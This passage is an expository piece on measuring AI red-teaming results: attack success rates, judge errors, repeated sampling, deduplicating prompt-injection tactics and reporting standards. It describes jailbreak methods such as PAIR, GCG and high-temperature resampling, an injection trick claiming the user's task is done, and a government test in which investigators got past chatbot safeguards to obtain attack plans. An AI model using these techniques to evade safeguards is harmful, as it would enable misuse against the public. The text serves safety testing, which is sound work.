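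Two other attack families, TAP and PAP, use a language model to rewrite the request. The study ran both at full scale on all three target models, so it uses these two families to compare the models directly. Opus 4.8 was weakest on child safety, where 10.8% of attempts succeeded, and on cybersecurity, at 9.2%. Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 did not keep that improvement, and its weakest areas included economic crime. The most effective attack family also differed between models.

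Fable 5.1 therefore improves on Fable 5 against hidden instructions but not against these jailbreaks. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 similarly gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A model can improve in one area without improving in the other, because ignoring a stranger's instruction in a web page is a different task from refusing a user's harmful request.

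A test can also vary the wording widely and send each prompt only once. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes such a test by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming. People wrote 1,849 prompts covering eight kinds of cyberattack capability and 20 tactics, and Scale AI ran them on six models in September 2026. A model judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

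The worst model, which has downloadable weights, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Chance has little effect on averages over so many prompts. At 44%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, if the prompts are a random sample of the kind Scale AI would write. But a model with a rate just under 1% may still have produced up to 18 violations, and one reply per prompt isn't enough to tell whether a jailbreak works reliably or succeeded by chance.

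The number of tactics also limits what the test can show about combinations. Eight capabilities and 20 tactics give 160 pairs, so an even spread would put about 12 prompts in each. If a model violates the rules on 1% of prompts, most pairs will contain no violations.

Oathout and colleagues recommend judging what the user asked for before reading the reply, because a harmless answer can make a malicious prompt look innocent. They also write four requests on the same topic, with increasing risk, to check that the model becomes more cautious. These are not variants of one request, since the right answer changes. The purpose is to catch models that refuse legitimate security work. The violation rates above don't measure this, since a model that refused everything would score 0%.

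### Old results and new models

Many widely quoted attack success rates are for models that few people still use. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) collected published success rates for attacks on agents that operate a computer, including 98% for one method against GPT-4o. It points out that headline figures tend to come from older models and from the most vulnerable model in each study.

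The study then ran 793 trials of its own, varying the kind of attack, the standing instructions and the website. None of the 140 attacks on multi-step tasks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Two other attacks appeared to succeed, but the correct answer to the task (a bank balance) had changed during the experiment. Reproductions of four well-known published methods also failed in all 40 trials.

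If the trials were independent, zero failures in 140 trials gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.1% on the failure rate, and zero in 40 gives 7.2%. These results are good evidence that the old attacks stopped working but weaker evidence about new ones, as the fresh search against Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained model showed.

The newer results are becoming outdated too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after Fable 5.1's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, which leaves the results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 several versions behind. Given what happened between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, testers can't assume that a newer version is at least as safe as the one before it.

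### The GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested chatbots as a determined user might. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on November 18, 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced feasible plans for physical attacks in under 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards reacted in every case, but investigators got around them with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

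The GAO's summary gives one outcome per platform and omits the number of prompts, refusals and failed approaches, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate per prompt. It also can't be used to rank the platforms, because each received only one of two scenarios and the GAO doesn't identify which platform produced which plan. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the GAO assigned the scenarios at random.

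At most, the result could support an estimate of the success rate for whole campaigns. If the platforms were a random sample of similar chatbots, four successes in four tries would put the one-sided 95% lower bound on that rate at 47%. But the GAO chose them because they were the most used. It also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. That objection is relevant to how much the chatbots helped an attacker, but not to whether their safeguards failed. The GAO accepts that the information wasn't new, and sees the danger in plans taking hours instead of weeks or months.

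The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test in May. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that the GAO used a paid US account, which has different moderation rules. A planned test could vary account type as well as tone or format.

The table compares the designs of five of these tests.

| Test | Wording | Repeats | What counts as a failure | What the result measures |
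|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, Fable 5.1 | 1,804 attacks on 37 scenarios | about four per attack | agent follows the instruction | chance of success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
| Malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 | one prompt per request | ten runs per prompt | model doesn't refuse | share of runs |
| Disguised requests, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | several disguises per request | none reported | confirmed jailbreak | share of attempts |
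| Cyber-misuse prompts, six models | 1,849 prompts, 20 tactics | none reported | model judge finds a usable offensive answer | share of prompts |
| Covert test, four chatbots | investigators' choice | none reported | investigators find the plan feasible | one outcome per platform, and the time taken |

Scale AI's low rates for closed models are consistent with the GAO's four successes. An investigator who sends a prompt every three minutes can send 240 in 12 hours. If each has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 91%. A complete plan takes more than one such answer, but the investigators could also change their prompts after each refusal, whereas Scale AI's prompts were fixed in advance.

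## What the failure counts can and cannot prove

Scale AI's violation rates and the GAO's count of successful campaigns both measure failures, but they are not directly comparable. Many published comparisons between models, or between attacks, still treat such results as comparable.

### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates are comparable and relevant to the claim. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it had.

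Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The first, GCG, spends 500 steps optimising a string of text to add to the request, and Huang and colleagues scored a single reply to the final prompt. The second leaves the request unchanged and samples eight replies at each of 49 settings, such as different temperatures. A scoring model then picks the worst of the 392 replies for the judge. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for the second attack.

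If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply on each try, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. An attack that gets 392 tries could therefore score far higher than GCG without being any better on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings from its intermediate steps.

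They then checked how much the settings themselves mattered by sampling 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. The share of single replies that succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

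Repeating a request unaltered also worked nearly as well as the best jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B at temperature 2.0. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though a different judge scored the replies.

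Many of those 160 requests weren't harmful, which probably raised both figures. One was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Harmless requests break the second condition, because answering them helpfully isn't a safety failure.

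Even a single attack can have several success rates. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral 7B with three instruction templates and one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, and the average across all nine was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the three templates had succeeded after three rounds. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all three figures.

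They also conclude from the 88% that different templates break different requests. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the 88% is based on three attempts per request and the 69% on only one. Running the best template three times would have shown how much of the gap came from the extra attempts.

None of this makes a many-try rate wrong, since a persistent attacker gets many tries. Testers can compare two models fairly if both get the same requests, the same number of tries and an equally accurate judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red-teaming meant only to show that a failure is possible. One confirmed promise from the refund assistant proves that it can make such promises, and the shop can start fixing the problem without knowing the rate.

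### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur instead calculates how far such a result should shift someone's belief between two possibilities, a higher failure rate p_u and a lower one p_s. For n independent runs without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ₀, so the closer Λ₀ is to 1, the less the result changes them.

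AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two candidate failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, observing no failures on all 520 gives a likelihood ratio, Λ₀, of 0.77 for the higher rate against the lower. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should then lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

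For exactly one failure in n runs, the ratio is

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

With the lower pair of rates, the likelihood ratio for one failure is 1.54, which raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. One failure is then stronger evidence than no failures. With the higher pair, Kaur finds that a clean result is the stronger evidence, but both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 runs, so a single failure reduces the probability of the higher rate to 13%.

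Setting Λ₀ to a target value τ and solving for n gives the number of clean runs that a claim needs:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

In the table, the lower rate is always half the higher one.

| Higher failure rate | Runs to halve the odds | Runs to cut them tenfold | Runs to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

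Kaur compared the sizes of eight public test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts, with the number of prompts needed to detect rare failures. Seven suites have the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model that fails 1% of the time, but none has the 2,995 needed if the model fails 0.1% of the time. A model with that lower rate would have a 59% chance of passing all of AdvBench. Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. A test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the largest suite has a 59% chance of detecting it.

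The audit assesses the size of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates. Some of the suites measure other things; XSTest, for example, checks whether models refuse safe requests. The calculation treats prompts as independent and covers only prompts like those in the suite.

When failures are rare, a test that better separates risky models from acceptable ones can be more useful than a longer test. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that a whole red-teaming campaign produces a failure on a risky model, and q₀, the same chance for an acceptable one. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one campaign that produces no failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Matching that ratio with the 0.1% and 0.05% rates would take 4,400 clean prompts. If q₀ is 85%, the ratio is 0.67, which is much weaker evidence, because the campaign usually produces a failure on acceptable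 models too. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, since the testers choose each prompt in light of the earlier replies.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know to have the weakness. The shop could run its campaign on a copy of the assistant with a deliberately weakened refund rule. If the campaign misses the weakness there, finding nothing in the real assistant is little evidence that its rule is sound. The other rate is harder to estimate, because the testers would need a model they know to be acceptable.

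In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, which allow more than 100 million valid variants, and tested 1,000 random variants on each model in summer 2026. They called a variant a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 500 variants, put together by an experienced red-teamer, produced 385 for Grok, 231 for Gemini and none for the other two models. The Grok and Gemini results are close to a positive control for the zero counts, because they show that the method can find universal jailbreaks in some models.

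Weak attacks can't explain the clean results on some models, because the same variants worked on two others. But zero failures in 1,000 still gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or 300,000 out of 100 million variants. Timm and colleagues therefore report the clean results as the minimum effort needed to find a jailbreak with their tools, not as proof that none exists.

### When the judge is wrong

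A judge's false alarms add up over many runs. How far testers can trust a flag also depends on how common real failures are. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give the formula for a judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct:

precision = πη / [πη + (1 − π)φ]

Here π is the share of runs that really fail, η is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and φ is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

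Suppose a simple scorer that looks for telltale phrases flags 90% of real failures (η = 90%) and 30% of harmless replies (φ = 30%). If 5% of runs really fail, then in 1,000 runs it flags 45 of the 50 failures and 285 of the 950 harmless replies. Only 45 of the 330 flags are correct, a precision of 14%. Even a much better judge has low precision when failures are rarer. If φ is 1% and only one run in 1,000 fails, the precision is 8%.

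A second judge can help by checking the flagged replies. If it accepts 85% of the real failures and 10% of the false ones, about 38 real and 29 false failures remain, and the precision rises to 57%. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Noumi and colleagues warn that the same model with two different prompts is practically one judge, and a second judge that repeats all the first one's errors leaves the precision at 14%.

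Real judges do share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four published judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, many combinations of judge, model and attack had accuracy near 50%, no better than guessing. For plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on a larger Gemma model. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

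These figures exaggerate how bad the judges are in general, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out nearly all the obvious refusals. But the ambiguous replies matter most when a single flag in thousands of tries counts as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N, the attack that tries many altered versions of a request, had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. Hughes and colleagues read the replies that their judge had flagged, so their results are less exposed to this problem.

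Errors can also make two equally safe models look different. With the same symbols, the measured failure rate is on average

measured rate = ηπ + φ(1 − π)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and 90% of the second's, and wrongly flags 16% of the first model's harmless replies and 30% of the second's.

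Testers who know these error rates can rearrange the formula to get π = (measured rate − φ) / (η − φ), which gives 50% for both models. The correction is much less useful for rare failures, because few testers know their judge's false-alarm rate φ to within a tenth of a percentage point, and an error that small can roughly halve the result. For example, if the measured rate is 1.2% and η is 90%, the corrected failure rate is 0.22% when φ is 1.0% but 0.11% when φ is 1.1%.

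Human review avoids this if someone reads every flagged reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies to a request before treating the model as broken. This helps with a judge's occasional mistakes, but not with systematic ones. If a judge misreads a refusal because the refusal quotes the harmful request, it will probably misread the next one that does.

Testers can also check the judge on replies from the test itself. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 replies from jailbreak attempts like those in their main test. Their automated judge flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The error rates varied by subject. False alarms reached 7.6% for chemical threats, and misses ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology.

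The misses affect the count of universal jailbreaks. With those average error rates, a variant that really works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had totals of zero, could still have jailbreaks that work on most requests. People can't find these misses by reading only flagged replies, so they also need to read a random sample of the replies that passed.

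Some replies can't be scored, for example because the connection failed or the text was cut off. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record these as passes. This can make a model look safer than it is if, as they expect, replies are blocked or cut off more often when an attack is working. They recommend a separate category for unscoreable replies, including those blocked by the provider. But a block is arguably a real pass if the same filter protects the product's users, so the failure criterion should state whether blocks count as passes.

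### Counting one attack many times

In *GPT-Red* and similar work, developers use successful attacks to train their models to resist new ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which a larger collection of attacks did not give better protection.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to write prompt injections against small open models. Each program attacked 560 pairs, each made up of a user's task and a malicious task. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 69% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it at least once on 33% and collected 4,282.

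The researchers then trained copies of the target models on each collection. They trained some copies to imitate safe actions and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the user's task without following the injection. They tested every trained model with three new attacks on 40 pairs from a different benchmark. The table gives the number of pairs hijacked by the most successful of the three.

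| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The model trained on the larger collection defended less well in three of the four rows, but three of the differences are only one or two pairs. If the 40 results were independent, the gap of eight in the first row would arise by chance about 8% of the time between equally robust models. The comparison shows no visible benefit from two thirds more attacks, but because both models were trained, it doesn't show that training left either of them weaker than before. Zorz adds that simple attacks had already broken all 40 pairs on the untrained Qwen model, so this is a test of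 known weak spots.

He and colleagues think that the programs kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs encourage variety only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed it changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text around the same trick. The count of distinct replies that Zhang and colleagues recommend would detect exact copies, but not this kind of rewording.

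To count tricks instead of texts, He and colleagues have a language model explain how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They convert the explanations into embeddings and look for a small set of basic tactics that can be combined to reproduce them. The method, called dictionary learning, minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the tactics, and Γ holds the amount of each tactic in each explanation. The first term penalises explanations that the tactics reproduce badly. The second term, weighted by α, pushes most of the amounts to zero, so each explanation contains only a few tactics. The researchers then merge nearly identical tactics.

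A language model grades how well the tactics found so far explain a new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. As RL-Hammer collected more tactics, its score on one set of unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell. The program by He et al. gives the attacker an extra reward for successes that the known tactics don't explain, and it reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama.

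Their program also collected more attacks than either rival (8,299 for Qwen). The models trained on those attacks did best in all four settings, so a large collection is not a problem in itself. With Qwen, the new attacks hijacked 8 of the 40 pairs after reinforcement learning and 1 after imitation. Variety may not explain the whole improvement, because the collections also differed in size and sampling. The coverage score is also only a rough guide, because language models write the explanations and grade the matches.

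A smaller test doesn't need dictionary learning. If all 12 of the refund assistant's failures involve a customer with a hospital story, the shop can report 12 failures and one apparent weakness. It can then fix that weakness and run the 12 variants again, several times each. If some still fail, the assistant probably had more than one weakness.

### What the testers were asked to find

The instructions given to the people or models that write the prompts also affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some listed kinds of harm with criteria for each, while others never defined harm.

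They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, PAIR refined them, and the researchers tried them on five open models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. The table shows the share of attempts that a model judge counted as successful.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate over attempts |
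|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly, or as one specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without or with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without or with a definition of harm | 18.7%, 15.1% |

Some differences are larger than the averages show. On GLM-5.2, attempts that named physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those that named one specific physical harm succeeded only 5.3% of the time, probably because the specific topic triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often overall.

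The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Instructions differed in whether they had examples or definitions depending on which of the five original exercises they came from, and those exercises also differed in other ways. The statistical model accounts for differences between the five originals, but not between the 45 rewritten sets. It therefore treats 100 prompts from the same set as more independent than they probably are, an error similar to pooling repeats of one variant. Feffer and colleagues saw the same patterns when a stronger model wrote the attacks, but that model worked from the same five originals. They didn't test how the instructions affect human testers.

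Two teams could get quite different failure rates for the same model because their instructions named different kinds of harm. In one study's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Instructions also limit what testers look for. Someone told to get a refund promise out of the shop's assistant may never check whether it gives away another customer's address.

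Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them where the full text could help attackers. Testers can also treat the instructions as another factor in the design. They can write several versions, use each to generate some of the variants, and compare the failure rates.

### What a report must state

Readers often lack the information to check what failure counts prove. Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures for leading models and found only one result with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. None of the nine stated how much related runs resembled one another.

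In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a reply worse than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five replies per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of bad replies. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of replies that failed, which is closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each kind of harm. The shorter list below also draws on recommendations from Chouldechova, Maple, Feffer, Noumi and their colleagues. The example assumes that the refund assistant's 12 failures came from two variants.

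| What to state | Refund test |
|---|---|
| Failure criterion | any promise of a refund outside the shop's policy |
| Target | model version, standing instructions, filters, temperature and dates of the test |
| Choice of variants | one request in all 81 combinations of four features, fixed in advance |
| Instructions to testers | the text given to the people or models that wrote the messages |
| Runs | ten per variant, each in a new conversation |
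| Counts | 12 failures, 798 passes, no unscoreable replies |
| Attack success rate | 1.5% of runs; the one request failed at least once in 810 tries |
| Spread | six failures in each of two variants |
| Standard error | 0.3 points for these 81 variants, 1.0 for the wider population of wordings |
| Judge | its error rates on this assistant's replies, and how many flags and passes people read |
| Distinct failures | one apparent weakness, if both variants use the hospital story |

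When no run fails, the report should give an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a standard error, and include the result of a positive control. If none of the 810 runs had failed, the shop could state with 95% confidence that the average failure rate for these 81 messages was below 0.37%.
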